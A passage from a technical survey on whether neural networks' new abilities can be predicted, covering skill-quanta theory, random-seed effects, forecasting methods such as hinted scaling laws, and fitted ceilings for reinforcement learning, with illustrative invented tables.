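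The next table shows an invented example with α = 1. Each prediction that needs a missing skill adds 1 to the loss, and the network learns a skill after 1,000 examples of it. The skills omitted between rows follow the same pattern.

| Skill, by frequency | Share of predictions that need it | Training examples before the network learns it | Distance from the floor afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
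| 1st | 61% | 1,600 | 0.39 |
| 2nd | 15% | 6,600 | 0.24 |
| 4th | 3.8% | 26,000 | 0.13 |
| 8th | 0.95% | 105,000 | 0.071 |
| 16th | 0.24% | 420,000 | 0.037 |
| 32nd | 0.059% | 1.7 million | 0.019 |
| 64th | 0.015% | 6.7 million | 0.009 |

The network learns each skill abruptly, but learning the 64th lowers the average loss by only 0.00015, so the later steps would blend into a smooth curve on a chart of average loss. Each row uses four times as much data as the one before, and in the later rows the remaining distance falls by about half each time.

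In this theory, there is always a rarer skill that a big enough network with enough data would learn, so the only ceilings are the loss floor and the available resources. The theory predicts that networks learn rare skills late, even if people would value those skills highly.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data containing 500 different parity problems, some much more common than others. The networks learned each problem suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a power law. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, a family of real language models that EleutherAI released for research. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but for most tokens it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting these tokens draws on many skills at once. That may be right, but gradual learning with no separate skills would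 produce much the same pattern.

We can also test the theory against published scaling laws. If the loss falls with the number of parameters as N^(−α), the theory predicts that it falls with the amount of data as D^(−α/(1+α)). Hoffmann's parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 that his team reported. But the corrected fit to the same experiments has a parameter exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, while the fitted data exponent is 0.366. Kaplan's results also disagree with the prediction, because the loss fell faster with data than with parameters. The simple version of the theory is therefore incomplete at best.

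*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of frequencies from a model in which related data form clusters. In this model, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, not one after another. The two theories can therefore predict similar loss curves but differ on whether individual abilities appear suddenly.

### Combining skills

Other theories focus on tasks that need several skills at once. In 2023 Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal assumed that each piece of text calls for a random combination of basic skills. They argued that if scaling halves a model's excess loss, the model should handle pairs of skills about as well as it previously handled single ones. A thousand basic skills make about 8 trillion groups of five, but a training set of 10 trillion tokens contains only 100 billion passages of 100 tokens. If each passage used one group,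 the training set would lack nearly all of them. A model that could handle most of these groups would have to combine skills in groups that never appeared in its training data.

Maya Okawa, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues studied how image generators trained on simple objects learn to combine properties. A model that has to get an object's shape, colour and size right succeeds only if it has learned all three, so its success rate rises late and steeply, as exact-match scores do on long answers. Lubana and colleagues later compared a model's learning of an artificial language to percolation, in which random links between points suddenly join most of them into one cluster. In their account, the training text links objects to properties, and once there are enough links, a model can generalise to pairings it has not encountered.

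These accounts predict that complex abilities arrive after simpler ones, and the percolation account adds a threshold that depends on the structure of the data. Applying either to a real language model would require knowing the model's basic skills. The December 2023 blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* points out that people often do not know how to break a complex task into simpler parts until they have solved it.

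### The role of chance

All of these theories treat the result of training as fixed by the network and its data, but it also depends on chance. A random seed is a number that determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the scores formed two separate groups. Some runs learned a method that worked on longer numbers, while others with the same design and the same kind of data largely failed.

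As the networks grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually. This can produce a jump, as in the following invented example, where successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%.

| Size of network | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 31% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| 4 | 55% | 52% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 65% | 90% |
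| 6 | 90% | 82% | 90% |

Zhao and colleagues found that performance rose steadily with network size for some seeds and abruptly for others. Someone who trained only one network of each size would probably find a sudden leap somewhere in the middle, at a size that depended on the seeds. In a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the size range because fewer runs succeeded as the networks grew, although the successful runs kept improving. This may explain some of the benchmarks on which larger models do worse before they do better.

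Network size also had a threshold. Highly successful runs first appeared when the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer in the tests of width. One-layer networks added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size at which successes appear the minimum capacity. A typical run needed a larger network to succeed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

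The two groups also remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring rule had not created them.

Repeating the experiment on large models would have cost too much, so the team instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the final attention layer and output weights with random values. They then trained each model further on mixtures of news and MMLU exam questions, using 80 random seeds per mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, its runs split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing, and above 20%, all of them scored about 25% or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with 10% exam questions. A model that scores near zero on a four-option test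 is not giving valid answers, so this experiment mostly tests whether models learn the answer format and shows little about the role of chance in acquiring knowledge.

A grammar experiment is better evidence that networks trained identically can learn different rules. To turn "The dog that has barked will sleep" into a question, an English speaker moves "will", the main auxiliary verb, to the front. A simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary would produce "Has the dog that barked will sleep?" The questions in the training data fit both rules. When the networks had six layers, most of the 80 runs applied the English rule every time, but some applied the simpler one every time. With three layers, the runs clustered around applying the English rule 70% of the time, and few followed either rule consistently.

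### Random timing in language models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary language models. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from ten seeds, with up to 154 checkpoints per run. The tasks included repeating a string, continuing a numbered list, and working out from a sentence about John and Mary which of them received something. They counted an ability as present when the model's most probable next token was correct.

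On the string task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten runs did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Successful runs of the same size acquired the ability at widely varying points in training, though larger models acquired it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints.

To find the cause, the researchers took the attention patterns from just after a jump and imposed them on the model from just before it. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. In the string task, these heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, much like the pair in the Zorb Quill example. Evidently, the rest of the earlier model could already use the right pattern, but the heads did not yet produce it. These tasks suit the explanation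 particularly well, though, because when the answer is a word already in the text, directing attention to that word comes close to supplying the answer.

Artificial tasks allowed a cleaner test. In one, each output bit was the parity of some or all of the input bits, as in the earlier parity experiments. With 8 input bits, the networks learned the task however many bits each output depended on. With 32, they almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps, except when each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. In another task, each output depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row of a grid. When the rows were 512 cells long, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. They began learning after about 100 steps when the researchers biased attention towards the relevant cells, so the apparent ceiling came from failing to find those cells.

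Architecture also mattered. More attention heads helped on both tasks, but more layers made the parity task harder and the grid task easier. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a learned fixed pattern, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the grid task. Baherwani and colleagues caution that their language models all had fewer than a billion parameters and that the abilities were elementary. They also found that an ability could arrive at different times for different examples of the same task, so even "the model can repeat strings" doesn't describe precisely what a model has learned in a given run.

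### Abilities that "appear at" a given scale

These results suggest that an ability may not appear at a single model size. A few lucky runs may succeed at one size, half at a larger size, and nearly all at a still larger one. These sizes also depend on the data and the length of training. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters came from comparing single models, so it does not show whether a second 6.7-billion-parameter run would also have failed.

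Failure in one run is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. If 30% of runs at some size would acquire an ability, a single run misses it 70% of the time, and five independent runs all miss it about 17% of the time. Repeated failures would be stronger evidence, but developers are unlikely to repeat a $500 million training run five times. A network below the minimum capacity for the ability would fail no matter how many times it was trained.

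It is unclear how much the random seed matters in the largest models. The small models succeeded more reliably as they got bigger, so abilities well within a large model's reach may hardly depend on the seed. The seed would then matter most for abilities at the edge of what a model can learn, which are the ones people cite when they claim to have found a limit.

### The missing theory

No theory yet lets a developer predict from the architecture, data and compute of a planned training run which abilities the model will acquire. Such a theory would need to specify the skills in the training data, how often each is useful, how likely training is to find each one during the planned run, and which combinations of skills each real task requires. In the artificial experiments, the researchers knew most of this because they had designed the tasks. Michaud and colleagues, for example, built 500 skills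 into their parity data. For ordinary text, they developed a method that automatically groups a model's predictions into possible skills, but they describe the results as tentative.

Analyzing trained networks has not yet closed this gap. The analysis by Nanda and colleagues took a lot of manual work on a network that did one task, and they thought researchers would need automated methods and more general measures of progress to study larger models. Three years later, Baherwani and colleagues still called it an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

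Researchers can rule out abilities in advance only in narrow cases. A standard one-layer transformer cannot form the two-step copying mechanism, and gradient-based training cannot quickly learn long parities from noisy examples. Neither result identifies a task that the next large language model will be unable to do.

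## Tests of whether new abilities can be predicted

Developers can try to forecast abilities without a theory by fitting a curve to small models' scores on a task and extending it to a larger model. They then compare the forecast with the larger model's actual score. Because the fit excludes the larger model's results, the test partly answers Wei's objection that a smooth curve found afterwards is not a forecast. Researchers have run several such tests since 2023, with very mixed success.

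### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early test on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that each ask for a Python function. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how well it would do, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

C is training compute, a problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and α and k are fitted constants. On a logarithmic scale, raising the pass rate from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, so progress on hard problems shows up early.

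OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because a model has to solve a problem at least once before anyone can estimate its pass rate, and very low rates take many attempts to measure. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast of GPT-4's performance was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. But smaller models could already solve all of these problems occasionally, so OpenAI was forecasting improvement in an existing ability, which is easier than forecasting a new one.

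The same report describes a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect. The model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, in cases where the outcome suggests the wrong answer. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models got larger, but it rose with GPT-4.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) includes harder problems by sampling answers until one is right. This can detect very rare successes, but a problem that a model solves once in 100,000 attempts takes 100,000 attempts on average. The method's forecasts for HumanEval were less accurate for one series of models than for another, though they improved when the researchers fitted each problem separately.

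### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, examined whether an ability can be forecast when every available model still performs at chance. They found that fine-tuning makes the jump in performance appear in weaker models. A model that fails a task when given only a few examples in its prompt may succeed after further training on hundreds of examples. The more examples it trains on, the weaker the model can be and still score above chance.

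The researchers used saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They described accuracy on a task as

accuracy = A · max(E − loss, 0) + B

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" models accuracy as staying at a baseline until the model's pre-training loss falls to a threshold, then rising in a straight line as the loss falls further. The paper measures how this threshold moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, fits a curve to those values, and extends it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The extended curve predicts the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

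The researchers checked the method on four benchmarks that larger open models had already begun to solve, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold on all four, and often closer. An error of 0.1 can still mean a large difference in compute. Under the Chinchilla replication's formula, lowering the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about 12 times as much compute. This figure is only a rough guide because the text and models were different.

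In some cases, the method worked with models trained on a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, that gives roughly ten months' warning. The straight line is also of little use for predicting how good the model will eventually become. Snell and colleagues chose it to locate the point where accuracy starts to rise, and were less concerned with accuracy after that.

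### How often accuracy follows a simple curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how accuracy changed as loss fell on a broader range of tasks, using 46 from earlier work by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 tasks (39%), accuracy improved smoothly and stayed close to a simple formula. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

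Lourie and colleagues classified whole curves and did not try to predict the largest models' results from those of smaller ones, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts. A method like Snell's might anticipate some of the jumps, and some of the smooth curves might bend at scales beyond the largest model tested.

The same benchmark can also give different curves when different groups run it. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose and fell in one group's results but improved steadily in another's. The groups' tests differed in the number of answer options, among other things. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are especially erratic because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options.

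The text used to measure loss can change which training data appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on questions about short passages. At a given loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored higher, but when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models scored higher.

These comparisons involve different training data, and loss seems to be a better guide when the data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with equal loss had similar abilities as long as their pre-training data were the same, even if they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer. A developer can train its small test models on the data it plans to use for the large one, but people outside the company usually don't have that data.

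### How far ahead forecasts are accurate

Forecasts become less reliable as the gap in compute grows. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured this with the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict how the largest one, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, would do on 128 GSM8K problems. They started with the cheapest checkpoints and added more expensive ones step by step, making a new forecast each time from the formula

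−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

Forecasts of the pass rate on a single attempt were reliable only when the fit included checkpoints trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error was then around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 3.7% or 6.7%. Without such checkpoints, the fitted constants were also unreliable.

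The researchers also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability a model assigns to a correct worked solution. The formula's constants stayed stable across about five orders of magnitude of compute, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. To use it for a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict the probability that model will assign to the solutions.

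Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, obtained small errors over a shorter distance. Their team at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. This formula produces an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times as much compute halves the logarithm of the accuracy, so the new accuracy is the square root of the old one. A model family that starts at 1% would then reach 10%, 32%, 56% and 75% with successive tenfold increases in compute.

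The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the benchmark scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. The fits used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Like OpenAI's forecast, the team's forecast predicted abilities that the smaller models already had.

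A fixed formula may not suit curves with so many shapes. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network to forecast accuracy curves, using 144 training runs of open models with up to a billion parameters. The network predicts accuracy over the last 80% of a new run from the accuracy scores in the first 20% and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual tokens of text.

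Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. The network also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on 13 tasks left out of its training. Its ranges, which were meant to contain 80% of future scores, contained 77.6%, so its uncertainty estimates were fairly good.

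However, a developer can make this forecast only after the first fifth of a larger model's training. The 66 tasks were all classification tasks, in which the model picks from a fixed set of answers, so the result may not extend to writing a proof or a program.

### Giving hints to models that fail

A model that cannot solve a problem may still rank a good next step highly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran expert solutions through a model and recorded, for instance, how often the expert's next token was among the model's top choices. They used these measurements to forecast accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of other methods.

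In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford University made the test itself easier by giving models help from worked solutions. They controlled the amount of help, H, with H = 0 as the original test. In truncation, the first of their three methods, the prompt includes the beginning of a solution. At H = 0.4, the model reads the first 40% and has to finish the problem. In masking, the prompt contains the whole solution with some words hidden at random (60% of the words at H = 0.4). The researchers removed the final answers from the solutions so that models could not simply copy them.

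The third method, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The researchers added the two models' scores,

combined score = model's score + H × teacher's score

and chose each token using the result. As H increases, the teacher has more influence over the answer.

Under all three methods, accuracy generally rose smoothly with more help, even for models that scored near zero without it. More help also had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers therefore fitted a single formula to both:

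accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. L and A are the lower and upper levels that the curve approaches, and F is a floor that keeps accuracy flat until the ability appears. β₁ and β₂ measure the effects of scale (C) and help (H). To forecast a large model's score on the original test, the researchers entered its compute and set H to zero.

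### Why hints recover a signal

In an invented example, the asymptotes are 0 and 1, there is no floor, each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to the sum inside σ, and a full hint adds 6.

| Hint level | 10^19 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.06% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 18% (forecast) |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 4.7% | 18% | |
| 0.75 | 4.7% | 18% | 50% | |
| 1 | 18% | 50% | 82% | |

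Without hints, the three small models would get about zero, one and three questions right on a test of 256. Luck could easily change those numbers, and many different curves would fit them. With full hints, the same models score 18%, 50% and 82%, so the effect of scale is easy to measure. Comparing the rows shows how much hints raise the scores.

The forecast requires both effects. The 10^20 model with a full hint scores 50%, so the sum inside σ is zero. Removing the hint subtracts 6, and increasing compute a thousandfold adds 4.5. The total is −1.5, so the forecast score is σ(−1.5), or 18%.

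This calculation assumes that a hint helps large and small models equally, and that its effect shrinks in proportion to the hint. Both assumptions were approximately true in the Stanford data, but the fit was worse for some combinations of models and methods, particularly when scores were near the minimum.

A hint must also leave the model some work to do. As a control, the researchers considered a test that supplies the right answer with probability H. At H = 0.5, every model that scores zero on its own would score 50%, so the scores would not show which model is closer to solving the problems. The researchers proved that no method can improve a forecast if its hinted scores depend only on the hint level and the original score. Truncation and masking can improve forecasts because a stronger model makes better use of half a solution than a weaker one does, even if neither could have started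 the problem alone.

### A forecast across a thousandfold gap in compute

The main test used Delphi, a series of base models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters and solved 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. Models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP solved only 0.5% to 2%. Logit mixing used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher, with the solution to each problem in its prompt.

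| Method | Largest model used in the fit | Error in forecasting the 25.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With hints (logit mixing) | 10^20 FLOP | Within 3 points |
| Without hints | 10^20 FLOP | 13 points too low |
| Without hints | 10^22 FLOP | 12 points too low |

The forecast with hints spanned a thousandfold increase in compute, starting from models that could barely do the task. It is the strongest result of its kind among these tests, and it is evidence against the view that the arrival of an ability is unpredictable in principle. A developer relying on the forecast without hints would have expected about half the true accuracy.

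The forecast's accuracy depended on training several copies of the small models with different random seeds, which can affect when an ability appears. The researchers repeated the forecast with nine different sets of small models. When they averaged over seeds, the mean error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6. When they used only the original seed at each level of compute, the mean error rose to 10.2. There was only one model at 10^23 FLOP, so nobody knows how much chance affected its score.

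The researchers also tested truncation and masking on four families of released models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3. They used problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. They averaged the forecasts from the two methods. Across these results and the Delphi results, the median error was 4.3 percentage points with hints and 21 without them.

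Part of that gap arises because the unhinted curve predicts badly when it has almost nothing to fit. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% on AIME for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. But guessing zero would have been off by only 12, so the 21-point median is an easy standard to beat. A more sophisticated method, which predicts the probability of the solution text first and then accuracy, also failed on Delphi, with errors of 16 to 24 points when fitted only to the smaller models.

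Averaging may have helped because the errors of masking and truncation partly cancelled out. When forecasting Delphi models more than ten times beyond the fit, masking gave predictions that were much too low, and truncation gave ones that were much too high. These errors may not cancel out on another benchmark.

The main comparisons also exclude cases where every model in a family scored zero, because van Adrichem and colleagues consider those predictions trivial. But a forecaster doesn't know in advance that every model will score zero. A forecaster looking for a ceiling would benefit from knowing whether the formula correctly predicts that an ability will stay absent or wrongly predicts that it will appear.

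### Where accuracy levels off

Most of these tests are about when accuracy rises. They provide much less evidence about where it stops rising, and in some cases the researchers chose the upper limit themselves. In their main formula, Krajewski and colleagues assume that accuracy approaches 100% with unlimited compute. They also offer a version with a maximum below 100%, but only to allow for mislabelled or ambiguous questions. That maximum would reflect flaws in the test rather than a limit on the model's abilities.

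The Pythia results show that a fitted limit can be far below what other neural networks achieve. In the formula based on compute, E₀ was about 2 for a single attempt at each GSM8K problem, which implies that the pass rate would never exceed about 14%. A second formula, for the same models and problems, treated parameters and training tokens separately and gave an E₀ of 3.87, which implies a limit of about 2%. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on the benchmark in 2023, though it used a chain of thought and its training data included some of the benchmark's training examples.

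The hinted law's upper asymptote, A, is no better as an estimate. In the logit-mixing test, every model's accuracy approached the same level as the teacher's logits were given more weight, so A reflected how well the teacher could do when shown the solutions. The largest Delphi model's accuracy, 25.9%, was well below any plateau. That early in the rise, different asymptotes make little difference to the forecast, so it can be accurate even if its asymptote is completely wrong.

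### Abilities nobody has listed

All of these methods start with a named task. OpenAI needed programming problems with automatic checks, and Snell and colleagues needed examples to fine-tune on. Hu and colleagues tested their forecasting network on 13 tasks it had not seen, but people had already written those tasks and scored the model being forecast on them during the first fifth of its training. None of the methods can find abilities that nobody has thought to test.

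The need for reference solutions narrows the range further. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the Stanford team generated solutions with leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and kept only the correct ones. It ended up with 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because it had to drop any question for which it could not generate a correct solution. The team was forecasting when smaller models would be able to do what larger ones already could. For an ability that no current model has, people would have to write the solutions, and an open problem in mathematics has no known solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to build benchmarks that have verified solutions and that the best models have not already mastered.

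Even when a forecast lists an ability, it may not cover the way models gain it. A hinted law predicts accuracy under a fixed prompt and sampling method. A law fitted to models that answered mathematics questions directly would not have included the improvement from asking them to reason step by step. The same problem arises when developers add tools or a new kind of training after the forecast.

Forecasts of listed abilities could still be useful for specific dangers. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest applying hints to tasks such as computer hacking, where a model could start partway through a successful attack and try to finish it. One such test costs an estimated $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt with a leading model, so a method that needs fewer attempts would save a lot of money. The Stanford team has not tried this, and someone would first have to complete the attack.

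## Whether reinforcement learning has a measurable ceiling

Researchers often estimate the ceiling of reinforcement learning by taking a model's scores during training, fitting them with a curve that levels off, and reporting the level it approaches. These estimates matter because developers now use a lot of compute for this stage. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), though this was only 3.75% of the compute used to pre-train the model.

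### What the fitted number means

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training set, and every 100 steps they had the model attempt each of them 16 times. They described how the overall pass rate R grew with compute C as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

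R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the asymptote. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A is therefore an estimate of the pass rate that one model would approach if the same training continued indefinitely. With an A of 0.61, the model might solve 61% of the problems every time and the rest never, or it might solve each problem 61% of the time. A alone therefore doesn't show that 39% of the problems are too hard for the model.

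The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Two runs, for example, used ScaleRL, the team's combination of existing techniques, but one let the model write about 14,000 tokens per problem and the other about 32,000. With the shorter limit, the fitted values were A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. With the longer limit, they were A = 0.645, B = 1.89 and C_mid = 11,272 GPU-hours.

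At 10,000 GPU-hours, C_mid / C is 0.254 for the short limit. Raising that to the power 1.92 gives 0.072, and 1 / 1.072 is 0.93, so the model has made 93% of its eventual gain. The same calculation for the long limit gives 44%. The pass rates in the table assume an invented starting rate of 40% for both runs.

| GPU-hours | Share of gain, short limit | Share of gain, long limit | Pass rate, short limit | Pass rate, long limit |
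| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 79% | 18% | 56.5% | 44.3% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 44% | 59.6% | 50.9% |
| 20,000 | 98% | 75% | 60.6% | 58.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.7% | 94% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 98% | 61.0% | 64.1% |

Someone who stopped at 10,000 GPU-hours would have preferred the short limit and seen its curve flatten. The plateau was real, but it depended on a setting the researchers could change.

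### Choices that move the asymptote

Khatri and colleagues repeated one run three times and concluded that differences in A below about 0.02 could be due to chance. Several changes had larger effects. Increasing the batch size (the number of attempts the model learns from in each update) from 768 to 2,048 raised A from 0.610 to 0.645. Smaller batches looked better early on but then fell behind. With a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, A reached 0.710.

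The most striking change corrected a numerical mismatch. The software that generated the model's answers and the software that trained it used slightly different arithmetic, so they computed different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, which means the mismatch had been lowering the apparent ceiling.

The asymptote also depended on the formula that turns successes and failures into updates. Runs using two newer formulas had much higher asymptotes than runs using DAPO, a widely used one. Within DAPO, changing the limit on how far a single update can push the model also changed the asymptote. Other choices mainly affected how soon a run approached its asymptote, including how to average the loss over answers, how to rescale the rewards, and whether to penalise long answers.

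These effects do not simply add up. Removing one component at a time from the full ScaleRL recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, left the asymptote about the same in nearly every case. Even going back to the less precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still hurt the larger one. So no single number can describe how much a technique raises the ceiling for every recipe and model size.

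A fitted asymptote is the ceiling of one recipe applied to one model and one set of problems. The same team fitted curves to versions of four published recipes, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax, and ScaleRL had a higher asymptote than any of them. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a review, cautions that a better score may reflect a higher asymptote, a faster approach to the old one, or a change in what the test measures.

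### Forecasting the plateau from early training

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and then trained to 100,000. The later scores followed the curve closely, but the test was easier than it sounds because the curve was already nearly flat at 50,000 hours. According to the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its total gain by then and would have made 98% by 100,000.

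The estimated ceiling also depends on the type of curve. A power law fitted to nearly the same stretch of training gave an asymptote of 1.0, a perfect score, and leaving out more of the early data changed that to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The researchers rejected the power law because they had run the second half of training and seen the run level off near 0.65. Their search for the best sigmoid also considered only asymptotes between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0. This probably didn't matter here, since 0.645 is well inside the range, but it could matter for a run that is still climbing.

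Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run: a sigmoid, which levels off, and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted almost perfectly, so nobody could have told from those steps which run would plateau. The researchers then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run bent towards a plateau.

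The straight line predicted results better than the sigmoid over the range that the researchers tested, although it must fail eventually because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. The sigmoid would have implied a limit that the run showed little sign of approaching. Forecasts were also less reliable on programming and planning tests than on mathematics.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, conclude that the ceiling can be identified reliably only if a run is long enough to reach saturation. Most of their runs were too short, so they used the straight line. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), on models that learn to prove theorems, reports a fitted asymptote that moved by only 1.1% when the researchers left out some of the data. The paper still describes true asymptotes as unobservable and uses fitted ones only as an extra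 measure. As with the loss floor, a stable estimate can still be wrong if the curve has the wrong shape.

### Counting several attempts

An average pass rate can rise because a model solves new problems or because it solves familiar ones more reliably. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

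pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance per attempt has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Measuring this with exactly k attempts would be noisy, so researchers make a larger number n, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include one:

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

With 3 successes in 128 attempts, for example, pass@16 is 33%.

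Reinforcement learning can make a model better when it gets one attempt per problem (k = 1) but worse when it gets many (large k). Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems, and training raises that chance to 50% on six of them but cuts it to 0.01% on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves about 3 problems on average and the base model solves 0.2. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained model solves about 6.4 on average.

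| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 85% |

At 256 attempts, the four neglected problems look like a firm limit on the trained model. By 10,000 it is solving many of them.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

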